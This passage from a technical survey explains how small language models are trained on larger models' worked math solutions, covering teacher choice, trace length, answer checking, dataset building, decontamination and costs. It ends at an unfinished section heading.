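# Distilling mathematical reasoning from open and proprietary language models into smaller ones: methods, evidence, licensing and provenance

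## What it means to train a small model on a larger model's solutions

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller. In mathematics, a large language model writes worked solutions to thousands of problems, a program removes the solutions with wrong answers, and a small model trains on the rest. The small model is attractive because it runs on hardware that a university group or a small company can afford.

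A language model is a program that continues text. It breaks text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and training adjusts them. GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in some of the early work, has 175 billion parameters, while a typical student model has a few billion.

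Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text, which produces a base model. Training it further on a smaller, more specific collection is called fine-tuning. When the model learns to predict example texts token by token from that collection, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Most distillation of mathematical reasoning is supervised fine-tuning on examples generated by another model.

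### The text a student learns to predict

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reproduces a school word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver has to find the total. A training example built on this problem would have four parts in the format that Ho, Schmid and Yun used in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022).

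| Part | Text | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half that number in May. What is her total? | The student receives it |
| Reasoning trace | Half of 48 is 24, so May brought 24 sales. Together the two months make 48 + 24 = 72. | The student learns to predict it |
| Final answer | 72 | The student learns to predict it |
| End marker | A fixed word that closes the solution | The student learns to predict it |

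If the teacher's solution so far reads "Half of 48 is", training adjusts the student's parameters to make "24" a more probable next token, given the problem and those words. This is repeated for each token in the solution. Errors in predicting the problem text count for little or nothing. In the OpenAI fine-tuning service that Ho and colleagues used, they were weighted one hundredth as much as errors in predicting the solution. The procedure doesn't check whether a step is true, so the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's false steps just as it is trained to reproduce the true ones.

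The step-by-step part of a solution is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can make a large difference to accuracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of test problems after fine-tuning on solutions written by people, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. Written steps keep intermediate results in the text, where later steps can use them.

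Traces have grown much longer since then. Ho and colleagues capped their teacher's at 128 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes mathematics examples that average about 6,100 tokens. These newer traces include false starts, repeated checks and changes of approach, followed by a short, tidy solution.

A student model can learn from three kinds of training signal. The most common is the teacher's written solutions, which the student learns to reproduce. This is the only one of the three that requires nothing from the teacher except text. The second is the teacher's token probabilities, which carry more information because they also show how likely the teacher rated the tokens it did not write at each position. The third, used in on-policy distillation, is the teacher's score for every token in the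 student's own attempts, so training corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

### Why mathematics suits the method

Teacher models make mistakes that in most subjects only an expert reader can find, but a solution to a mathematics problem with a known final answer can be checked by comparing the two answers. Ho and colleagues discarded every solution whose answer differed from the known one. DeepSeek's researchers had their models put the final answer in a box and compared it with the reference using SymPy, an algebra software library that can match equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. Drawing several solutions per problem and keeping only those that pass such a check is called rejection sampling. Filtering matters most when the teacher is weak. The teacher in Ho and colleagues' experiments solved about 40% of the harder school problems they tested, so at that level the filter would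 discard more than half of its solutions.

An answer check doesn't test the steps, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. Ho and colleagues give an example in which a man earns $6,000 a month, spends a quarter of it on rent and a third on fuel, gives half the remainder to charity and hands $900 to his family, leaving him with $350. One of their student models also reached 350, so its solution would pass, even though it put the rent at $300 and the fuel at $150 and then took several further steps that made no sense.

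Ho and colleagues read a teacher's solutions to a set of questions about dates by hand and found faulty reasoning in 27.6% of those with right answers. The questions were multiple-choice with five or six options, which makes lucky guesses easy, so the figure is probably too high for problems that ask for a number. A student trained on all 170 solutions with right answers scored 60.4%, while one trained on only the 123 that also had sound reasoning scored 55.0%. When the larger set was also cut to 123, its student scored 50.5%. Sound reasoning therefore helped, but in this small experiment losing examples outweighed that benefit. Checking final answers doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof.

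### Benchmarks and pass@1

The same ease of checking makes progress easy to score. Three sets of test problems recur throughout the literature:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues created, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with roughly 1,000 of them reserved for testing.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems at five levels of difficulty, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, drew as a representative sample from the test portion of an older collection, MATH.
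- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with fifteen questions to a paper and a number as the answer to each; human entrants averaged 6.2 correct in 2025.

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Models normally pick their tokens with some randomness, so a model may solve a problem once and miss it the next time. To even this out, the DeepSeek team drew *k* attempts at each problem and took the average:

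$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* is correct and 0 otherwise. A problem the model solves in 48 of 64 attempts contributes 0.75, and the benchmark score is the mean over all problems. The team used 64 attempts per problem for AIME and 16 for MATH-500. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces the variation in the score due to chance on individual attempts, but not the variation due to which few problems the contest included.

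Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and it can be much higher than pass@1. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0%, and it scored 86.7% when the researchers took the most frequent answer among 64 attempts. Neither of the higher figures is comparable to another model's pass@1.

### Open-weight and proprietary models

A teacher can be open-weight or proprietary. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, under the licence its maker chose, and run it on their own machines. A proprietary model, such as GPT-3, stays on its maker's computers, and customers can use it only through a service from the maker or a reseller. Ho and colleagues used OpenAI's service for both their teacher and their main students. They could not find out exactly how the service had fine-tuned the students, so they repeated the experiments on smaller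 models that they could download.

A distiller can collect full reasoning traces and token probabilities from an open-weight teacher. Makers of proprietary reasoning models often show only a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace.

Language models that companies and journalists call "open-sourced" are usually released without their training data and training code. In ordinary software, the term means that the source is public, so anyone can rebuild the program, and the equivalent for a language model would include both. For example, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and its students, along with code for running them. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, also announces a release of the training data, but it prints "xxx" in place of the web address. Someone with the weights can use the model, fine-tune it and generate solutions from it, but can't tell from the weights alone what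 it was trained on.

### From soft targets to long traces

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. Hinton and his colleagues argued that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers hold useful information. For example, it may give a small probability that an image of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but a far smaller one that it shows a carrot. A small "student" model that learns these probabilities learns something about how the larger "teacher" generalises. On a test set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146, but the small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. In another trial, they removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected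 a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

Matching probabilities is harder for whole texts because the number of possible sentences is enormous. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes a crude workaround for machine translation. Kim and Rush trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. A single translation stood in for the teacher's whole range of possible outputs, although for one language pair it accounted for only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. Proprietary models can serve as teachers because the student needs only their text.

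Ho, Schmid and Yun applied the idea to reasoning in 2022. They prompted a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to think step by step, kept the solutions with right answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on them. The arithmetic results were mixed. On MultiArith, a set of short multi-step problems, the largest student scored 5% with step-by-step prompting alone, 33% after training on one solution per problem, and 53% after training on up to 64 different solutions per problem. On GSM8K, training on one solution per problem brought it to only 6.75%, far below the teacher's 40.26% and hardly above the 6.14% of a student trained on answers without reasoning. On three other arithmetic sets, training on answers alone worked better than training on one solution per problem.

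That is hard to reconcile with the large benefit from written steps that Cobbe and colleagues had measured. Part of the explanation may be that Cobbe's models could use a calculator, while Ho and colleagues' students had to do the arithmetic themselves and often got it wrong. One added 33 and 44 and wrote 83. A trace is of limited use to a student that cannot carry out its steps. *TinyGSM* (2023) avoided this problem by having a later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo, write both the problems and their solutions, with each solution written as a Python program so that the computer does the arithmetic. Training on this material raised a 1.3-billion-parameter student's score on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%.

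By late 2024 the strongest traces came from a new kind of model, the large reasoning model. OpenAI released the first, o1, as a proprietary service in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers without giving it human solutions to copy. Because R1 came under the permissive MIT License, anyone with enough computing power could now generate long, complete traces. DeepSeek had already generated such traces itself and fine-tuned six students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on some 800,000 examples, about half of them mathematics. Even the smallest student outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME.

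Anyone who wants to train a small model this way needs to know whether it will work for their student and problems, and whether it is permitted. Scores as far apart as 6.75% and 68.2% on the same benchmark suggest that success depends heavily on the teacher, the form of the solutions and the student's starting point. Ho and colleagues did their whole project for $1,981 in OpenAI fees, so price is not much of a barrier, but many proprietary services and some open-weight licences restrict the use of a model's outputs to train other models.

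## Choosing a teacher for a given student

A teacher that solves more problems doesn't always produce a better student. A small model may learn little from text that is much longer and more intricate than what it would write itself. The choice therefore depends on the student's size and how the teacher writes, as well as the teacher's scores. It also depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning its maker lets customers see.

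### The learnability gap

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and four from Meta's Llama 3 family. All were "instruct" models, which their makers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The training sets used the same 7,500 MATH problems with different solutions.

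One comparison varied trace length, using long traces that often revisited earlier steps from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, and short traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size. Another varied teacher size, using solutions from the 72B and 3B models in the Qwen2.5 family. Each score below is an average over five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, the 2024 AIME, the AMC (an easier contest that feeds into the AIME) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems).

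| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
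| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

Every student of 3B or less did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The teacher's size had less effect on the small students. Only the three smallest did worse with the 72B teacher than with a smaller one, and the 1.5B student lost less than a point.

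Differences of a point or two could be chance, because each student attempted each problem once and some of the tests are short. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points on that test, and two such questions account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points by which short traces beat long ones for Qwen2.5-3B. On the much larger MATH test, however, the same student scored 61.0 with short traces and 56.2 with long ones, so the advantage of short traces for this student is probably real.

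As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Mix Distillation, which trains the student on both kinds of solution. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 when trained on one fifth long traces and four fifths short ones, better than with either kind alone. It averaged 45.8 with one fifth large-teacher and four fifths small-teacher solutions. Llama-3.2-3B gained less, reaching 35.1 compared with 33.1 on short traces only. One fifth was the best share they tried on the Qwen student, but the best share may differ for other students.

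The reason small students struggle is less clear. After students trained on long traces or a large teacher's solutions, the tokens whose rankings changed most were largely stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". The students may have learned a reasoning model's style more easily than its ability. A 1.5B student already specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size, so the researchers suspected that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow the traces. Base models had a larger gap than instruct models.

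### An intermediate teacher

Li and colleagues compared one kind of training with another. *MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compared students' scores before and after training, and found that training on long traces lowered them. The teacher was a 32B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On a similar set of five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 30.3 to 21.3 and Qwen2.5-3B from 39.4 to 31.9.

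Qwen2.5-7B's score also fell, from 45.9 to 40.5, although a 7B student in the earlier work did slightly better with long traces than with short ones. The choice of teacher may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' 3B student averaged 40.3 with traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and 33.5 with traces from DeepSeek's 32B model. The second score is close to what Ding and colleagues measured.

Ding and colleagues addressed this by putting a 14B model between teacher and student. They first fine-tuned this assistant on the strong teacher's long traces, keeping only those with correct answers. Using the assistant directly as a teacher helped little, and the 3B student scored 33.1, still well below its score before training. They then merged the assistant's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, which requires no further training. The merged model wrote traces about half as long.

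Students trained on these medium-length traces improved on their original scores, reaching 33.0 at 1.5B, 43.3 at 3B and 49.4 at 7B. The merged assistant produced better training material than the strong teacher, although it averaged only 56.4 on the benchmarks against the teacher's 72.8.

The improvement is less solid than it looks from the averages. At 7B, most of it came from the AMC, where the score rose from 40.0 to 52.5, a difference of five questions. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same student dropped from 72.6 to 70.4. Ding and colleagues also tested the one-fifth mixture, with which the 1.5B student scored 32.5. A difference of half a point hardly justifies training and merging an extra model.

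### Unfinished solutions and concise teachers

Some of the learnability gap may come from students that run out of tokens before they reach an answer. A student trained on long traces writes long traces, and tests normally limit output length. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 280,000 correct solutions from each of two open-weight teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the Qwen teacher's full traces hit the 8,192-token limit on 6% to 15% of questions, depending on the fine-tuning method. These failures were concentrated on long symbolic traces.

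Unfinished answers could also explain Ding and colleagues' results for the 7B student, which improved slightly on the easy problems of GSM8K after training on long traces but lost eight points on MATH-500. Their limit was higher, at 16,000 tokens, so unfinished answers may explain only part of the loss. When a small student gets worse, counting its unfinished answers first helps avoid wrongly blaming the teacher.

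Griot and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between the teachers. Both solved about the same number of questions, but gpt-oss-120B's traces were roughly half as long. With all parameters trained on full traces, the overall scores across subjects were:

| Student | Trained on Qwen3.5-397B | Trained on gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 75.4% |
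| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 84.4% |

The smaller, more concise teacher was at least as good as the larger one for every student. Only about a third of the training examples were mathematics, so the size of the advantage may differ for mathematics alone. The gpt-oss-20B student had a teacher from its own family, which may have made the traces easier to learn.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to find good recipes for reasoning data, gives more direct evidence against choosing a teacher by leaderboard. It compared several teachers under the same sampling settings. Students of QwQ-32B scored on average 2.6% higher in mathematics and 1.9% higher in programming than students of DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 is about twenty times larger and was the stronger solver on several tests. R1 led by 23% on JEEBench, for example, which draws on Indian engineering entrance examinations.

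Teachers differ in more than ability, so choosing one requires looking at their traces as well as their scores. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) used teachers that included both of these models and gpt-oss-120B, and describes the gpt-oss traces as concise and DeepSeek-R1's as more detailed. A practical test is to have each candidate teacher solve the same few thousand problems, train a separate copy of the student on each teacher's solutions, and compare the results.

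### Rewriting traces to suit the student

Changing the traces is an alternative to changing the teacher. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, argue that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models good at finding answers, but not necessarily at writing explanations that a small model can learn from. DeepSeek-R1's traces often contain failed steps, which are approaches it tried and abandoned. The researchers trained three students on 10,000 traces with failed steps and, separately, on 10,000 without. The students generally scored higher and wrote shorter answers after training on the traces without failed steps. However, problems that lead to failed steps are probably harder, so the two sets may have differed in other ways too.

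Their method, CARD, trains a small model to rewrite the traces that contain failed steps, and leaves the others alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the rewriter partly for text that the student could have predicted. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_{\text{rewriter}}(c_t \mid q,\, c^{\text{orig}},\, c_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \pi_{\text{student}}(c_t \mid q,\, c_{<t})\Big)$$

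Here *q* is the problem, $c^{\text{orig}}$ is the teacher's trace, and $c_t$ is the next token of the new version. The rewriter has read the teacher's trace, and a low value means the student would have found the next token likely without reading it. A similar term keeps the student's probabilities for the final answer close to those it would have after reading the original trace. Any rewrite that still contains a failed step receives no reward. Luo and colleagues report that students trained on the rewritten traces beat students trained on the raw ones, both on mathematics and on unfamiliar kinds of question.

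Griot and colleagues had two ordinary language models condense the teachers' traces to between 9% and 21% of their length, with an instruction to keep the essential steps. Training on the condensed traces lowered overall accuracy for every student, even the one with 0.8B parameters. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that small models learn better from short traces. But an ordinary model's short solutions are complete, while condensing a long trace can merge steps and drop the calculation between them. Griot and colleagues' students also trained on far more examples than Li and colleagues' did, which may have helped the smallest of them cope with long traces. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had even more examples, also learned from long traces, though it was not shown whether short ones would have worked better.

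Training data can also start from the student's own writing. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model correct the student's attempts, then used an untrained copy of the student to choose among the versions. In question answering over several documents, this raised an 8B student's score on the training task from 34.2% to 58.4%, compared with 42.6% when the student trained on its own correct but unedited attempts. The method has not yet shown the same benefit in mathematics, where a correction cannot be checked against supplied documents.

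### What each kind of teacher supplies

Most of these methods need the teacher's full traces, which favours an open-weight teacher. Luo and colleagues point out that methods that train on the teacher's token probabilities, including on-policy distillation, generally also require the student to share the teacher's vocabulary, the list of tokens into which a model divides text. A teacher from another model family may therefore be usable only for its written solutions.

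Makers of proprietary models withhold full reasoning traces partly to discourage distillation. For a mathematics problem, the visible answer often includes a tidy worked solution and a summary of the reasoning, but not the search that led to the solution. A student cannot learn from such solutions when to abandon an approach, because they leave out the failed attempts.

Summaries of a teacher's reasoning can still help a student. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a 4B student to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Copying only the actions of an open-weight teacher raised the student's success rate from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. They also penalised the student for drifting from its original behaviour, so it kept its own way of reasoning. With visible outputs and reasoning summaries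 from GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model, the same student reached 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, its score rose from 3% to 28%.

Full traces appear to be better where they are available. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes the importance of protecting exact traces. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that students OpenAI trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. The account gives no scores, so it does not show how large the advantage was. The tasks were programming and defensive security, and Kopiczko and colleagues also used software tasks. In such tasks the visible output includes every action the teacher took, whereas in mathematics much of the work happens inside the hidden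 trace.

The condensed traces in *Compress-Distill* are the nearest mathematical counterpart. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B scored a few points higher on the mathematics questions when trained on full traces from the Qwen teacher than on condensed ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.1% with full traces and 70.2% with the better of the two condensed sets, because after training on full traces it so often ran out of room to finish its answers. These questions were mostly school-level arithmetic and algebra, and the loss from condensing could be larger on contest problems that need more search. The condensed traces were also produced from the whole trace with the aim of preserving its logic, which may not be true of a provider's summary.

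Removing the reasoning altogether hurt performance more. Qwen3.5-9B scored at most 78.1% across all subjects when trained only on final answers, compared with 86.2% when trained on full traces with the same fine-tuning method. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that later reinforcement learning can close much of the gap left by missing traces.

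### Teachers for students of 1.5B, 7B and 32B

Suppose that a group has about 10,000 checked problems, three general-purpose instruct students to train, and permission to use any of the teachers.

For the 1.5B student, the best starting point is an ordinary instruct model of around 32B that writes short, complete solutions, with a reasoning model supplying about a fifth of the examples. At this size, training on short traces scored seven points higher than training on long ones, and the mixture did nearly as well as the intermediate teacher, which takes more work. A 72B teacher would be more expensive and is unlikely to help. A proprietary teacher's tidy solutions should handicap this student less than the others, although no experiment here tests that directly. If the group can switch to a 1.5B model that already specialises in mathematics, a larger share of long traces is worth trying.

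The evidence is most divided for 7B students. Long traces from one teacher slightly beat short ones, while long traces from another left the student worse than before training. An open-weight reasoning model with concise traces, such as gpt-oss-120B, is a sensible first choice, since it helped or matched every student in Griot and colleagues' comparison. The group should keep the teacher's traces whole but drop any that contain failed steps or are too long for the student to finish within its token limit. A second run with QwQ-32B as the teacher would be a useful check. If the student leaves many answers unfinished after both runs, the half-length traces of a merged 14B assistant are worth the extra work.

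A 32B student should get full traces from a strong open-weight reasoning model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it scored 73.0 with long traces and 59.3 with short ones, the largest difference they found. The teacher that wrote the long traces was no bigger than the student and came from the same developer. The shared developer may have helped, since Llama-3.3-70B gained only 3.8 points from the same traces. A proprietary model would have to be a much better solver to make up for its hidden reasoning for this student. A trial on a few thousand problems is a better guide than benchmark scores for choosing between two strong open-weight candidates.

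## Building a set of problems and checked solutions

After choosing a teacher, a group needs problems for it to solve and a way to discard bad solutions. Four published datasets illustrate most of the choices. OpenMathReasoning has 540,000 problems and 3.2 million solutions. NVIDIA researchers built it for their winning entry in a contest for mathematical models (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*). OpenThoughts3 has 850,000 mathematics examples, and its makers tested each step of their pipeline separately. s1K has only 1,000 problems (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *s1*) and LIMO only 817 (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *LIMO*), both picked from much larger pools.

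### Collecting problems and removing duplicates

Moshkov and colleagues started with 620,000 discussions from the Art of Problem Solving forums, a community for contest mathematics. A language model extracted 580,000 problems and sorted them by type. The researchers removed problems that lacked context, as well as multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which a solver can often guess. They rewrote proof problems as questions that have a final answer but need similar techniques. The rewritten problems make up 260,000 of the 540,000 in the finished set.

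Automatic extraction can drop a condition or a diagram from a problem. Muennighoff and colleagues discarded about 2,500 of 54,116 questions for faults such as references to missing images. If the teacher model gives a different answer on every attempt, the problem may be missing something less obvious, so it is worth reading by hand.

The choice of problem source makes a large difference to the student's score. *OpenThoughts* trained the same 7B student on 31,600 examples from each of 21 sources, and its average mathematics score ranged from 38.6 to 58.8. The two best sources, one written by a language model and the other by people, gave almost the same score. Mixing more than two sources lowered the scores, so OpenThoughts3 takes all its mathematics problems from one source.

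A single source can be too narrow if the student will face other kinds of mathematics. *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced half of a set of forum contest problems with questions from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, where questions are more often at university level. Contest scores stayed level or rose slightly, and the student did better on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

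Popular problems turn up many times, often with small changes in wording. Exact matching misses reworded copies, while looser matching can merge two problems that differ only in a number. The choice between exact and looser matching had no clear effect on training in the *OpenThoughts* experiments. Duplicates do more harm when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. Of the 384 test problems in AMPLE-MATH, a dataset described in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), 202 also appeared in another group's training data, because both datasets drew on the same collection. Splitting contest problems by year is a simple safeguard. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) describes a set of 671 problems from one competition, with those from 2011–2021 used for training and those from 2024–2025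 for testing.

### Sampling solutions and checking answers

Rejection sampling keeps only the attempts that pass the check, so its yield depends on how often the teacher is right. If the teacher solves a problem with probability *p*, then *k* attempts give

$$\text{expected solutions kept} = kp, \qquad \text{chance of keeping none} = (1-p)^k$$

With eight attempts, a problem the teacher solves 90% of the time contributes about seven solutions. One it solves 10% of the time contributes fewer than one on average and has a 43% chance of contributing none. Making the same number of attempts at every problem therefore fills the set with solutions to easy ones. With 32 attempts, the chance of getting no solution to the harder problem falls to 3%. Moshkov and colleagues drew up to 32 solutions per problem, with more for harder problems, and kept 3.2 million of the 5.2 million solutions.

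Extra solutions can partly make up for a shortage of problems. In *OpenThoughts*, fewer problems with multiple answers each worked about as well as more problems with one answer each. Its final set has 16 answers per problem.

Because the same answer can be written in many forms, Moshkov and colleagues asked a language model whether the teacher's answer matched the reference in the context of the problem. A strict comparison rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, while a model judge may accept wrong ones. Neither error is visible in the totals of accepted and rejected answers, so the most direct way to find them is to read a few hundred verdicts, including rejections. If the rejections cluster on answers that are intervals or matrices, the checker is probably rejecting correct answers.

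The reference answer can also be wrong. The usual sign is that the teacher's attempts agree with each other but not with the reference. Du and colleagues generated 16 solutions per problem. When none matched the forum's answer, they replaced it with the most common generated answer. They inspected the forum answers they had replaced and found them typically noisy or incomplete. But if even one solution repeats the forum's mistake, the wrong reference stays, and the pipeline keeps that solution and discards the correct ones.

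A pipeline can filter solutions on more than whether the answer is correct, but it takes a training run to show that a filter helps. To teach models to run Python code during long reasoning traces, Moshkov and colleagues generated 1.2 million solutions and kept about 15,000, mainly those in which the code was useful. In the next round, the same usefulness filters made results worse, so the team dropped them.

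When several solutions pass, some may suit the student better than others. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) had a teacher write several corrections of a student's failed attempt, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept the one whose first eight sentences after the error had the highest average log-probability under the student. For both students they trained, this gave higher average scores on five sets of mostly school-level problems than the other methods they compared.

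### Problems with no known answer

Moshkov and colleagues found no answer on the forums for 90,000 of their problems, and the 260,000 rewritten proof problems also had none. In both cases they treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as correct. Nearly two-thirds of the problems in OpenMathReasoning therefore have answers chosen by a vote among model outputs.

Majority voting works if correct attempts agree and wrong ones scatter over many answers. It fails when the teacher keeps making the same mistake, such as counting every arrangement twice. The wrong answer then wins the vote and the pipeline discards the correct solutions, while the acceptance rate looks normal. A narrow majority is a useful warning, but a mistake that most attempts share produces a wide majority, and only a different model or a person is likely to catch it.

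Labeling voted answers is useful because it lets developers leave them out later. The model that won the contest trained on a subset without the rewritten proofs, but the versions that Moshkov and colleagues released afterwards used the full set.

### Filtering by difficulty and length

Problems that a model solves easily add little to training. Du and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b attempt each problem 16 times at its lowest reasoning effort, and removed those it solved more than 80% of the time. This cut the contest problems from 175,000 to 85,000 and the Stack Exchange problems from 651,000 to 262,000. *OpenThoughts* used a small OpenAI model to answer every question and kept the questions with the longest responses. This method needs no reference answers, and it raised mathematics scores by about four points over random selection.

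Ye and colleagues tested difficulty more directly with three sets of 500 problems, ranging from easy MATH problems to past AIME problems, all with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A 32B student trained on the AIME problems scored 51.5% on the 2024 AIME, about 16 points more than one trained on the easy MATH problems. Some of the gain may come from practising on the same kind of contest, but the AIME-trained student also scored highest of the three on MATH-500.

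A strict difficulty filter also collects broken problems, because a problem with a wrong reference answer looks unsolvable. Most problems in s1K are ones that two Qwen models had failed. When Muennighoff and colleagues graded the teacher's traces for the final 1,000, only 53.6% were correct. Many of the failures probably reflect real difficulty, but some of the answers marked wrong may be correct.

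Length limits remove hard problems too, because a trace that hits the limit never reaches an answer and the check rejects it. About a tenth of the 7.5 million traces in Nemotron-Math are longer than 16,000 tokens, roughly the limit that Moshkov and colleagues set for their teachers. Counting the solutions that end without a final answer shows how many a limit cuts off. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a compromise, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens in a first stage of training and 32,000 in a second.

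### Decontamination

Decontamination removes training problems that also appear in the tests. It wastes the least work when done before the teacher has written any solutions. The simplest method searches for shared runs of words or tokens, called n-grams. Muennighoff and colleagues used runs of eight, and *Nemotron-Cascade* used nine.

This method can remove unrelated problems and miss copies of test problems. Many AIME problems contain the nine-word phrase "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers", so a nine-word match would remove many that are otherwise unrelated. A translated or thoroughly reworded copy of a test problem would pass. Moshkov and colleagues instead had a language model compare their problems with those in popular benchmarks, which removed about 10,000 of 550,000. This can catch rewording, but it depends on the model's judgement.

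A student model that scores much higher on old contests than on new ones of similar difficulty may have trained on the old problems, so the safest test is a contest held after the training problems were collected. Even a clean distillation set can't undo any earlier exposure to test problems during pretraining.

### An illustrative costing

Suppose a group draws eight solutions to each of 10,000 problems, accepts 60% of the solutions, and uses an average of 8,000 tokens per trace at a price of $1 per million output tokens. These numbers are illustrative, though the acceptance rate is close to OpenMathReasoning's 62%.

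| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traces generated | 10,000 × 8 | 80,000 |
| Traces kept | 80,000 × 0.60 | 48,000 |
| Tokens generated | 80,000 × 8,000 | 640 million |
| Cost | 640 × $1 | $640 |

Each accepted trace costs about 1.3 cents, including its share of the spending on rejected traces. At $5 per million tokens, the total would be $3,200. Checking with a judge model, reading samples by hand and repeating failed runs would add to the cost.

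The total of 48,000 doesn't show how many problems the set covers. If the teacher had a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, all but about seven of the 10,000 would have at least one accepted solution. If it always solved 6,000 problems and never solved the others, the total would be the same, but 4,000 problems would have no accepted solution. Real teachers fall between these cases, so developers should also record how many problems have an accepted solution.

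### What small and large sets showed

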